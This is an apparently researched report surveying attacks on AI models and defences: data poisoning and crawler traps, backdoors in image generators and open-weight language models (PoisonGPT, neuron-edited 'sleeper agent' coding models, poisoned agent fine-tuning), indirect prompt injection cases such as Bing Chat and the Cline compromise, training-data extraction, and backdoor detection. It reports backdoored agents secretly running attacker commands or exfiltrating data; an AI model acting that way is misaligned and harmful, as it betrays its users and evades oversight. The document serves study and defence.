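Website owners have similar tools for text. Crawler traps keep crawlers busy with generated pages, and some are also meant to poison training data. Nepenthes, released in January 2025, can fill its pages with babble for this purpose. AI Labyrinth, which the internet company Cloudflare introduced two months later, instead uses AI-written pages based on real facts, because Cloudflare wanted to waste crawlers' time without spreading misinformation.

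Poison Fountain, an openly hostile project launched in January 2026, asks website owners to feed its faulty text and code to AI companies' crawlers. The project claims on its page that small quantities of such data can significantly damage a language model. Futurism, citing The Register, reports that the people behind the project work for major American AI companies, though this rests on the word of The Register's source.

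Nobody appears to have measured any damage. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues traced this material only as far as the training data. A trap can waste a crawler's time even if none of the trap's pages end up in a training set.

The claim about small quantities also seems to go further than the research supports. The backdoors that needed only 250 documents relied on a single trigger, whereas Poison Fountain's pages contain many unrelated errors. General damage from such errors depends on the poisoned share of the training data. A few hundred faulty pages among billions would probably make no measurable difference, so the project would need a very large number of participating sites. Researchers could test this by training two small models on the same corpus, with a known share of Poison Fountain's output added for one of them, and comparing the results.

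### Backdoors in image generators

Artists who use Nightshade want it to visibly damage the images a model generates. Researchers have also built backdoors for image generators. These don't affect ordinary images, so they would be harder to notice.

Several of these attacks target the text encoder, the part of a generator that turns a prompt into numbers. In *Rickrolling the Artist* (2023), Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting trained an encoder to treat ordinary prompts as the original did, but to replace any prompt containing a trigger with one the attacker chose. The trigger could be a single character, such as a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "o", so a user who pasted a prompt from a website might never notice it. The researchers did not have to change the part of the model that draws the picture. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026) argues that such attacks also shift the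 meaning of prompts beyond the trigger, which might help defenders detect them.

In *Silent Branding*, a 2025 attack, researchers edited a company's logo into many training pictures so that it blended in, for example as a print on a mug. According to the security company Lakera, models trained on these pictures added the logo to new ones without being asked. Lakera calls this a backdoor, but it needs no trigger, so it is closer to ordinary poisoning. Someone could plausibly try it for free advertising, since the logos would look like a harmless quirk of the model.

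*Losing Control* does use a trigger. The researchers poisoned the training data of ControlNet, an add-on that lets a user guide a generator with a picture such as a sketch. A subtle mark in the guide picture then made the generator produce sexual images, while guide pictures without the mark gave normal results. Lakera lists both attacks among the year's "incidents", but they are proofs of concept on the researchers' own models.

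*VAGUEGAN* (2025) makes a broader claim on weaker evidence. The researchers poisoned a small image generator, used its pictures to guide Stable Diffusion through ControlNet, and found traces of the poison in the output. They conclude that poisoned data can "compromise real-world generative systems". But Stable Diffusion was not trained on the pictures in this test, so its weights did not change, and the effect would end once the user supplied a different guide.

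Many people customise image generators by downloading small plug-ins, made by strangers, that add a character or style to an existing model. *Customization under Fire* (2026) studies how an attacker could poison these plug-ins. Sharing a poisoned plug-in may be easier for an attacker than getting pictures into a company's training set.

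## Demonstrations that tamper with published models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and publish the result. This avoids most of the difficulties of data poisoning. The attacker doesn't need a crawler to collect poisoned data or a filter to miss it, and can test the backdoor before releasing the model. The remaining difficulty is getting people to use the altered copy.

Altered copies are common on model hubs. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *Lazare, veni foras* that people who run models on their own hardware often don't use the original release, but a compressed version that needs less memory, a fine-tuned version, or a merge of several models. A modified file from a stranger therefore doesn't look suspicious in itself.

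### Harmful code and harmful weights

Reports about "malicious models" often fail to distinguish harmful code packed into a model file from harmful behaviour stored in the weights.

The risk of malicious code in model files comes mainly from pickle, a standard Python format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, which can call other Python functions. An attacker can include a command that runs as soon as somebody loads the file. Synacktiv, a security company, describes a manipulated file that opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can run commands on the victim's computer. Researchers have found malicious pickle files on public model hubs.

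The safetensors format removes this danger because its files contain no instructions to run. Each file lists the name, size and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, which the loading program copies into memory. But *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that safer formats and file scanners only stop code that runs on loading. A backdoor in the weights consists of ordinary numbers, which a safetensors file stores like any others.

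A backdoored chatbot can only cause harm if a person acts on what it writes. When a model works as an agent, software runs the commands it writes, so a backdoored model can attack the computer even if its file contains no code.

### PoisonGPT

In July 2023, Huynh and Hardouin, two employees of the company Mithril Security, showed how someone might distribute an altered model. In *PoisonGPT*, they describe changing one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the altered model named Yuri Gagarin.

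They used an existing method called ROME, which treats one table of weights, W, as a store of facts. When the model reads about the first man on the moon, the table receives a pattern of numbers, k, and returns another pattern that leads to the answer. ROME works out the pattern v that would lead to "Yuri Gagarin" and makes a small correction, Δ, so that:

(W + Δ)k = v

The method uses the correction that disturbs other facts the least. Huynh and Hardouin didn't need a poisoned dataset or a long training run.

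They uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", a misspelling of "EleutherAI". Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a toxic language benchmark, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. This is weak evidence that the edit was hard to detect, since nobody would expect a false fact about the moon to affect a toxicity score. One question about the moon landing would have exposed the edit, but a tester doesn't know which of countless facts to check.

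PoisonGPT exposed a weakness in how people share models, but it was not an attack on users. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the model's page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and was only for research. Huynh called the model "mostly an educational example with little impact". Mithril had not told Hugging Face about the upload, and Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril revealed what it had done. Because no hostile party was involved, the demonstration does not count as a confirmed compromise. There is also no evidence that anyone used the model in a real product.

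It also doesn't show how many people would have been fooled by the name. Anyone who spelled "EleutherAI" correctly was safe from this trick, because Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload to the group's page. According to Tech Newsday's *Mithril Security employs AI model to spread misinformation*, a Hugging Face spokesperson suggested safer file formats among other improvements. Safer formats would help against malicious code but would not have stopped PoisonGPT.

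### Cheap fine-tuning

An attacker gains much more from making a model write insecure programs than from changing one fact. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, a model announced in February 2025 that added a malicious script to the web pages it wrote. Planting this backdoor was also easy, taking fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear reported doing something similar in about an hour for less than $100. She lectures on cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the security company Semgrep, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). Antipov's *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта* (2026) describes the experiment more fully. Paxton-Fear first fine-tuned an open-weight model to write code in a different style, and it kept doing so even when told to go back to the old one. She then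 used ten examples to teach it to write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely, and it did so with new prompts and in unfamiliar subject areas. She also found larger models easier to alter, as Bowen and colleagues had in most of the model series they tested.

Antipov is clearer about the cost than about the success rate. He writes that the model "regularly" produced vulnerable code, but doesn't name the model or say how often this happened. He calls the result a backdoor but doesn't describe a trigger. If the model put the same flaw in everybody's code, ordinary security checks would have a good chance of catching it. A backdoor that activated only for a particular victim would be more dangerous.

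*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, describes a more selective attack. The company's researcher altered five open-weight models using LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computing power by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The models behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried, but inserted a potentially malicious payload whenever they edited a file belonging to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Antipov reports that David Kaplan of the company Origin built a model that was also triggered by the victim's normal work. During drug-development work, it stole data by sending it out through an email tool without telling the user.

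### Editing a few neurons

*Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons*, which Microsoft published on 10 November 2026, describes an even smaller change. Zeng and colleagues used a method they call Lazarus to turn models into "sleeper agents" by editing fewer than ten neurons, without retraining the rest of the model.

The neurons are in one of the model's last processing steps, shortly before it chooses the next token. Each neuron's contribution is:

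contribution = silu(g · h) × (u · h) × d

Here h is a list of numbers representing the text so far. The weights g and u determine how strongly the neuron responds to that text, and d determines which tokens it makes more likely. The function silu is close to zero for strongly negative inputs, so a neuron can be almost inactive on most text and strongly active on a few passages.

Many neurons are dormant, meaning switching them off hardly changes the model's predictions. Zeng and colleagues rewrote a few of these so that a trigger makes them push the model towards a chosen command. Each supplies one token, so a seven-token command needs about seven neurons. A short command is enough for the kind of attack Hu and colleagues tested, in which the agent downloads and runs the attacker's program.

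They tested the method on three open-weight models, using recorded agent sessions and a harmless command that prints a message. These are the results for two of the models when the trigger appeared during the agent's work:

| Model | Edited neurons | Sessions used to fit the edit | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
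| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

The figure of 23 sessions slightly understates the work involved, because the researchers used further data to select the neurons and choose the best of 18 settings. They report no dollar cost, but the edit required only a few hundred small adjustments to a handful of neurons.

The Nemotron model never produced the command in 2,169 test sessions without the trigger, so the true rate could still be as high as about 0.14%. The edited Qwen models solved 37 of 88 terminal tasks, compared with 41 for the original. Each model had only one attempt at each task, so chance could explain the difference. A user would be unlikely to suspect tampering from it.

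Most of these tests checked which tokens the model would predict at points in a recorded session, rather than letting an agent work freely and seeing whether the attack succeeded. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In a live demonstration described in TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, an agent whose model had ten edited neurons worked normally for three turns on a server repair. It then encountered a "connection refused" error and issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script. The demonstration shows that the attack can work in practice, but not how often it does.

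Success also depends on the victim's software, because different agent programs expect commands in different formats. Zeng and colleagues trained one modified version of Qwen to cover many formats. In triggered tests, it predicted the full command correctly 75% of the time with one program whose format was in the training data, 26% with another such program, and 40% with a program whose format was not. An attacker who publishes a model for strangers to download should therefore expect a lower success rate than the headline 98.8%.

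In February 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discovered the attack's central idea on its own, which is that someone could edit dormant neurons one by one and chain them to produce a command. Zeng and colleagues think such assistants make attacks on weights easier to engineer. They also found that the edits leave unusual patterns in the weights that a scanner can look for.

### Retraining coding agents

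Two days after the Lazarus announcement, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft warned in *Trained to betray* (2026) that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved versions of a model) could make coding agents run an attacker's commands. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta* (2026), in which Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned such agents and tested them in sandboxes.

The researchers started with about 2,400 recorded sessions in which a larger model had solved coding tasks. They added poisoned sessions in which the agent came across a trigger, for example in a file, and then attacked the user's computer by deleting files, leaking the user's commands or opening a reverse shell. For each poisoned session, they added a matching clean one so that the model would learn not to attack without the trigger. They used this data to fine-tune Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion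 parameters.

The attack needed many poisoned sessions to work. The researchers tested the models on five open-source projects that were not in the training data. With 10 or fewer poisoned sessions per 100 original ones, the attack never succeeded on these projects. With 25 per 100, average success rates ranged from 33% to 63%, depending on the model and the type of attack, and with 50 per 100, they ranged from 84% to 95%. An attack counted as successful only if the command ran and did what the attacker intended, so these figures are stronger evidence of practical harm than predictions on recorded sessions.

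Someone who publishes a finished model controls all of its training data, so the large dose is no obstacle. The dose matters a great deal for poisoned datasets, because the attacker would have to supply between a third and a half of the data, counting the matching clean sessions, to get these results. A developer who adopted an attacker's entire dataset would be exposed, but a contributor who slipped a few examples into somebody else's dataset probably couldn't achieve the same effect this way.

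Fine-tuning also made the agents worse at ordinary work. The researchers tried to repair this with reinforcement learning on clean tasks, which left the backdoor intact. These are average scores, in per cent, on two coding benchmarks:

| Model and benchmark | Original | After planting the backdoor | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0 | 24.1 | 35.6 |
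| 4 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9 | 38.1 | 40.9 |
| 9 billion, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| 9 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3 | 47.4 | 47.3 |

Syros and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning recovers most or all of the loss. That fairly describes the smaller model, but it is true of the larger one only if runs that exceeded the time limit are excluded. Users would notice an agent that often ran out of time, though they might blame clumsy fine-tuning.

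The backdoor worked best in Claude Code, the program used to record the training sessions, where it succeeded in 97% of tests with the smaller model and 91% with the larger. In OpenAI's Codex, which uses a different format for commands, the rates were 37% and 63%. The researchers could also restrict the attack to Claude Code by making it depend on a tool that only that program offered, so somebody who tested the model in different software would find nothing wrong.

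Users who read the models' written reasoning could notice an attack before it happened, because the models had learned to mention the trigger there first. When the researchers removed those remarks from the poisoned sessions, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% for the smaller model and zero for the larger. However, Syros and colleagues suggest that other training methods might hide the attack.

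They report no dollar cost for this experiment either. Fine-tuning used one A100 graphics processor, and the reinforcement learning used four A100s or four newer B200s. A small company could easily get this hardware, but the work required much more skill than fine-tuning on ten examples.

### What the victim has to do

An altered model can't hurt anyone while it sits on a hub. For an attack on an agent, the chance of harm to a particular person is roughly:

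P(harm) = P(runs the altered copy) × P(trigger appears) × P(model writes the command) × P(command takes effect)

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The Microsoft experiments concentrate on the last two. None of the demonstrations measured how many people would choose an altered model over the original, and Syros and colleagues deliberately did not upload theirs. The demonstrations' high success rates are therefore weak evidence of how many victims a real attacker would get.

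The attack also depends on what the victim allows the agent to do. A command that steals passwords fails if the agent can't reach the passwords or the internet, or if the user has to approve each command and rejects that one. If the model writes vulnerable code, someone has to deploy the code without spotting the flaw, and the attacker then has to find and exploit the flaw.

People who only use a commercial chatbot can't download the wrong copy of a model, but they would be exposed if the company adopted an altered model or if an insider changed the weights before release, which Zeng and colleagues consider a serious risk for developers of closed models.

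### What signing and trusted publishers can prevent

A cryptographic hash, the kind of fingerprint Carlini and colleagues recommended for image datasets, can show that a downloaded model matches the publisher's file. A digital signature also links that fingerprint to a secret key that only the publisher holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if someone edits even one neuron after signing.

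A valid signature does not show that a model is safe. An impostor called "EleuterAI" could sign a poisoned model with its own key, and the signature would be valid. Checking the signature helps only if the user knows whose signature to expect. The user also needs to check the copy in use, because an intruder could alter the weights after the user has verified the download.

Relying on trusted publishers protects well against lookalike names, but less well against insiders or mistakes in the publishers' own training. A developer whose pretraining data contained an undetected backdoor would sign the finished model in good faith. Many users also want a compressed or fine-tuned version that the original developer never released, and the developer's signature doesn't cover changes made by someone else.

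Zeng and colleagues recommend recording those changes in a signed manifest that lists the model's origins, earlier versions and later fine-tuning. A hub could then compare the weights with those of the declared original. This comparison should work well against Lazarus, which makes large changes to a few neurons, whereas normal fine-tuning makes small changes to many. It would be less useful against the method in *Kerkoporta*, because the attacker does fine-tune the model and can describe the result as a better coding agent.

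Huynh and Hardouin proposed cryptographic proof that a model came from particular data and code, because retraining a model to check its origin is expensive and won't reproduce exactly the same weights. Mithril was developing a product to provide such proof, which gave it a commercial reason to emphasise the problem. The proof would expose a publisher who lied about the training data, but somebody would still have to recognise any poisoned examples in that data.

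Limiting what an agent can do helps even when all these checks fail. Zeng and colleagues advise users to keep passwords and important systems out of its reach, record its actions, and require approval before it runs commands with serious consequences. For models that only write code, an independent security review before the code is used can catch flaws from either a backdoor or an ordinary mistake.

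## Demonstrations of other flaws in live commercial products

Researchers can safely tamper with an open-weight model on their own computers, but not with ChatGPT, because only OpenAI can change its weights and anyone who managed to poison its training data would expose its users to the result. Other kinds of flaw are easier to study safely, and between February 2023 and March 2024 researchers demonstrated three of them on commercial products while affecting only their own sessions and accounts.

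### Instructions hidden in web pages

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" and tried the attack on Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that ran on GPT-4. Bing Chat could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser. The researchers wrote pages with instructions in a part that browsers don't display, opened the pages on their own computers and started chatting.

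In one test, Bing Chat got a name from a user who had said he was a journalist, then urged him to click a link containing a code based on that name. In others, it told the user they had won a gift card and needed to verify an account, or denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. The hidden instructions often gave only a goal, and the chatbot wrote the persuasive messages itself. It usually kept following the instructions for the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat ended a session if the user typed a known jailbreak, but it didn't apply that check to text from web pages.

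The attack compromised the system's integrity by making it serve a stranger's purposes instead of its user's. Greshake and colleagues say their instructions often worked on the first try, but they report no success rates, so it is hard to tell how reliable the attack was. Against the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, it was much less effective in large programs than in small examples. The researchers had no access to ChatGPT's plugins, which connected it to other services, so they tested similar functions in mock applications. In one, an email assistant forwarded the malicious instructions to everyone in the user's address book.

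The researchers reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft but describe no fix by either company. There was still no general fix in 2026. Constantin (*AI agent security*, 2026) reported that four research teams had compromised AI agents within ten days in July 2026, all through the same underlying flaw. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant.

Some models have become much harder to fool, however. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) invited the public to email an assistant and trick it into revealing a secret file. The assistant used OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It received more than 6,000 emails and never revealed the secret. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be below about 0.05%, so a million emails could still succeed up to 500 times.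 The test was also fairly easy on the defender. The assistant was told not to reply, so attackers couldn't learn from its answers, and after about 500 emails it noted that it was probably part of a security exercise.

### Text that ChatGPT had memorised

Language models memorise some of their training data word for word. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that ChatGPT had memorised more than it appeared to. Chatbots seem to memorise less than base models because they answer questions instead of continuing whatever text they receive. But an odd request made ChatGPT's model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, stop behaving like an assistant and produce what looked like random web text, some of it copied straight from the training data. The model produced memorised text about 150 times as often as it did under earlier methods.

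OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so the researchers combined four public collections into nine terabytes of text and searched them for the model's output. They counted a passage as memorised if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched. For $200, they extracted more than 10,000 different passages. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information and found that 16.9% contained real details the model had memorised, such as email addresses and phone numbers. These counts are probably too low, because when the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 of them, but the nine terabytes contained only 70.

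Another test showed why ordinary checks had missed the problem. The researchers gave the chat model the beginnings of 1,000 passages that they knew it had memorised, and it completed only 3.5% correctly. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model without the chat training, completed 75%. Chat training had apparently made the memorised text harder to extract without removing it. That fits the evidence that a backdoor learned in pretraining can survive post-training on clean data.

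This was a failure of confidentiality that affected people whose details were in the training data. The researchers discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August, and waited 90 days before publishing. They thank OpenAI for working with them on a remedy. The same request didn't work on any other commercial model they tried. But blocking one request leaves the memorised text in the weights, where another method may extract it.

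In January 2026, *Extracting books from production language models* reported that researchers had extracted thousands of words of the first Harry Potter novel, nearly verbatim, from each of four commercial models. The longest continuous passage was 821 words for GPT-4.1 and 9,070 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Companies have released newer models since, but the results show that memorisation was not limited to the ChatGPT of 2023.

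### Part of a secret model

Companies that keep a model's weights secret often sell access to the model through an API, which lets customers' software send it requests. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used OpenAI's API to recover the last layer of two of the company's models.

That layer turns the model's internal summary of the text so far into a score for every token it could write next:

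scores = W × g

Here g is the summary, a list of h numbers, and W is a table of weights with one row for each possible token and h columns. A model may have 100,000 possible tokens but only a few thousand numbers in g. Its lists of scores can therefore vary in only h independent ways, however many prompts it receives. The researchers collected scores for random prompts until every new list was a combination of earlier ones. They learned h, the model's width, from the number of lists they needed. The width gives a clue to the model's overall size. On the open model Pythia-1.4B, whose width is 2,048, the method gave 2,047.

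The attacker can also use the same lists to recover W × G, which is the layer W in a different coordinate system. G is an h-by-h matrix that the attacker doesn't know.

Commercial APIs don't show the scores for every token. OpenAI's showed probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it also let customers make chosen tokens more likely. By doing this to a few tokens at a time, the researchers could work out the remaining scores. Recovering the whole layer cost $4 for the model ada and $12 for babbage.

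Carlini, Paleka and colleagues also found the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the full layer would cost up to $8,000 for these models, but they did not extract it. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked the researchers not to publish them. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) had independently found a similar leak, and published an estimated width of about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

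The attack exposed the model's last layer, a slight breach of the model's confidentiality. The researchers saw no immediate practical use for the layer and no obvious way to recover a second one. OpenAI had approved the tests, and both OpenAI and Google later changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive. Those changes don't rule it out, since a slower version works without probabilities if customers can still adjust the scores. Whether a model sold in 2026 leaks its last layer therefore depends on what its API allows, which a company can change without retraining the model.

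### How these attacks compare with poisoning

| | Data poisoning | Indirect prompt injection | Extracting training data | Recovering a layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A way into the training data | A page, email or file that the system will read | An ordinary account | An API account with control over token scores |
| Delay before effect | Until the developer trains and releases a model | Seconds after the system reads the text | None, apart from the time to send requests | None, apart from the time to send requests |
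| Proof | Usually needs the trigger and the developer's records | Compare the system's behaviour with and without the text | Match the output to existing text | Ask the developer, or test the method on open models |
| Repair | Remove the poison and retrain, or train the behaviour away | Delete the text, though similar attacks will still work | Block the request, though the memorised text remains | Change the API |

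Graf and colleagues estimate that someone poisoning a corpus through web comments may have to try more than 100,000 pages. A prompt injection, by contrast, can work from one page if the victim's assistant reads it.

The delay matters mainly because it deprives the attacker of feedback. Someone who poisons web pages may wait months for a new model and, if the poisoning has no effect, won't know whether a filter removed the text or the model failed to learn from it. With a finished product, an attacker can try a request, see the result and improve it within hours.

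None of the three demonstrations required inside knowledge, but proving the flaw wasn't always easy. In August 2023, other people noticed the same strange ChatGPT output that Nasr and colleagues were studying, but didn't realise that some of it was training data. Recognising the training data required comparing the output with a very large collection of text. A poisoned answer is even harder to identify because there may be nothing to compare it with.

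Prompt injection is harder to fix permanently than a known backdoor, which makes it less clearly the lesser problem. A company can permanently remove a known backdoor by retraining the model on clean data, though this is expensive. Deleting a malicious web page is free, but the next page may work just as well because the model still receives instructions and data through the same channel.

### Why prompt injection reached real attacks sooner

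One well-documented attack involved the coding assistant Cline. On 21 December 2025, its developers set up an AI agent to sort the issues (problem reports) that people submitted on GitHub. The agent ran on Claude and could run commands, and its prompt included each issue's title. Anyone with a GitHub account could therefore try to give it instructions by putting them in the title of an issue.

*Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) explains how a misleading title could make the agent run an attacker's code. That code could then tamper with stored files reused by Cline's nightly release process, which held the keys for publishing new versions of Cline. Khan tested the first step on his own copy of the project, and the agent ran his code every time. He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, received no substantive answer despite several follow-ups, and published it on 9 February.

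Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes, but according to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company deleted the wrong key when it replaced its credentials. Eight days later, somebody used the exposed key to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw on users' computers without their consent. It stayed available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes a figure of about 4,000 downloads, though the number of computers affected may differ. The harm was small because OpenClaw is legitimate software and Cline found no other changes, but the attacker could have used the same key to distribute malware.

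Cline does not explicitly say that the intruder got the key through prompt injection, and Khan called that the most obvious path but not a certain one. He found signs that somebody had tampered with the stored files between 31 January and 3 February, before he published. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* also identifies an issue whose title someone had copied from Khan's public test project. This evidence makes prompt injection the likely route. The case still isn't a confirmed compromise as defined earlier, because nobody changed Claude's weights.

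Each difference from data poisoning helped the attacker here. Submitting an issue was free, and anyone could test the attack on a copy of the project, as Khan had. The agent also responded straight away, whereas someone poisoning the training data would have had to wait for a new version of Claude.

The power developers gave agents matters at least as much. In 2023, a hijacked Bing Chat could do little more than mislead the person reading its answers. The agent at Cline could run code near the company's publishing keys, so an attacker did not need to fool a person. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a similar pattern in other attacks, in which leading models were "highly resilient to direct compromise" and intruders targeted the software around them instead. The low cost of these attacks is another reason for their use, and it helps explain why attackers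 seldom bother with poisoning.

Real attempts at prompt injection now appear on the web, though most seem to come from site owners rather than criminals. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl and found 12,075 injections on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or about one host in 87,000. Site operators wrote roughly 81% of them, often to keep AI systems from using their content or to detect automated visitors. Some injections were meant to improve someone's reputation, like web pages planted to steer chatbot answers. The search relied on known phrases, so it would have missed attackers who avoided them.

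The researchers also tested injections on 13 models summarising web pages. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when given plain text, but the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was preserved. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) found that much of the hidden text for AI on GitHub came from projects giving instructions to agents that worked on the projects' own code.

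In August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were also developing tools for indirect prompt injection. Two months later, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) described emails, found by the security company Barracuda, that were written to deceive both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The emails are evidence that attackers have tried this, but an assistant may well ignore the injected prompts.

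Established companies have also used prompt injection. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud had been sending prompts that asked AI agents for their operating instructions and local data, as part of its anti-abuse measures. The company said in December 2026 that it would stop.

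## Searches for backdoors in finished models

People could use a backdoored model for years without noticing the backdoor. Ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger, and a backdoor, unlike a hidden prompt, leaves no text that somebody could find and read.

Researchers search for backdoors in two main ways. In weight analysis, they check a model's weights for statistical oddities, usually without running the model. In trigger inversion, they run the model and work backwards from the bad behaviour to an input that sets it off.

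### Weight analysis

In its simplest form, weight analysis requires a collection of models with the same design, some of them clean and some that the defender has backdoored on purpose. The defender then takes four steps:

1. Subtract the weights of a trusted original from those of each model, leaving only what training changed.
2. Summarise the changes in a few statistics, such as the size of the largest ones.
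3. Train a classifier on these statistics to tell the clean models from the backdoored ones.
4. Run the classifier on the suspect model.

Some detectors can check a new model quickly, but building the collection of examples they need is slow. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a detector that needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned examples for each base model.

The method also gets worse as models grow. Researchers usually score detectors by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In work that Khilar cites, the score fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion. A larger model has many more weights that change for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, which makes the backdoor's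 traces harder to find.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion began with image classifiers. For each category t, the defender searches for a small change, δ, that makes the model f put ordinary pictures x into that category:

minimise average error[ f(x + δ), t ] + λ × size(δ)

λ sets how much weight the search gives to keeping the change small. If one category needs a much smaller change than the others, it is probably the attacker's target, and the change found for it, δ, may look like the trigger. The search is practical because pixel values can change gradually, so the defender can calculate which small adjustment makes the model more likely to put the picture in that category.

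Text is made of discrete tokens, so a trigger can't be adjusted gradually during a search. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible k-token triggers at about 30,000^k. A computer testing a million candidates a second would need about ten months to try every three-token trigger and about 770 million years to try every five-token one.

The defender of a chatbot also doesn't know what bad behaviour to look for, because a chatbot can give any answer, while an image classifier picks from a fixed list of categories. Searching for the trigger and the bad answer together doesn't work reliably, according to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026). BAIT, another method, searches only for the answer. It assumes that a backdoored model, given an ordinary prompt and the first token of the attacker's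 answer, will write the rest without the trigger. The defender can therefore try each token in the vocabulary as the first one. This suits a backdoor that always produces the same sentence, but not one that produces insecure code, which can take many forms.

Abstract triggers, such as a topic, a writing style or a belief about the date, are even harder to find because there may be no particular string to search for. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from a model's internal activity, knowing in advance what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Methods that reconstruct triggers don't apply to poisoning that needs no trigger, such as poisoning that gives a model a general preference for one brand.

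### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to develop and test methods of finding backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes a series of contests run by NIST. In a typical round, NIST trained a set of models, backdoored about half of them, gave some to the competing teams as labelled examples, and kept the rest hidden. Each team submitted its detector as a sealed software package, and NIST ran it on the hidden models without an internet connection and published the scores. NIST did not let the teams examine the hidden models themselves, because a person might have identified the backdoored ones by hand.

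| Type of model | Models | Hidden from the teams |
|---|---|---|
| Language models for single tasks, such as judging sentiment | 6,882 | 4,536 |
| Image classifiers | 6,790 | 2,096 |
| Cybersecurity models | 2,568 | 1,716 |
| Reinforcement learning agents | 1,912 | 1,324 |
| Object detectors | 918 | 653 |
| Large language models | 194 | 169 |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially in later rounds with bigger models. Weight analysis worked best on small models when the teams had clean models for comparison. A detector that worked on one type of model often failed on another. Many detectors were also very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which a real attacker would not disclose.

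Only about 1% of the models were large language models. In the first round that tested them, in April 2024, the top detectors from four teams all scored a perfect 1.0. This result is less impressive than it looks because there were only 12 hidden models, and each backdoor linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response. Early versions of these backdoors had been easy to detect. For example, a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the last two words whenever the first appeared. NIST later made subtler backdoors, in which the model answered a question correctly and then began advertising an invented product.

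The backdoors in that round also had to work more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the lowest was about as good as guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker backdoors had lowered scores much less, by a median of under 0.05. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* also found that detection depends heavily on how intensely the attacker trained the backdoor. An attacker who can accept a 50% success rate may therefore be harder to catch.

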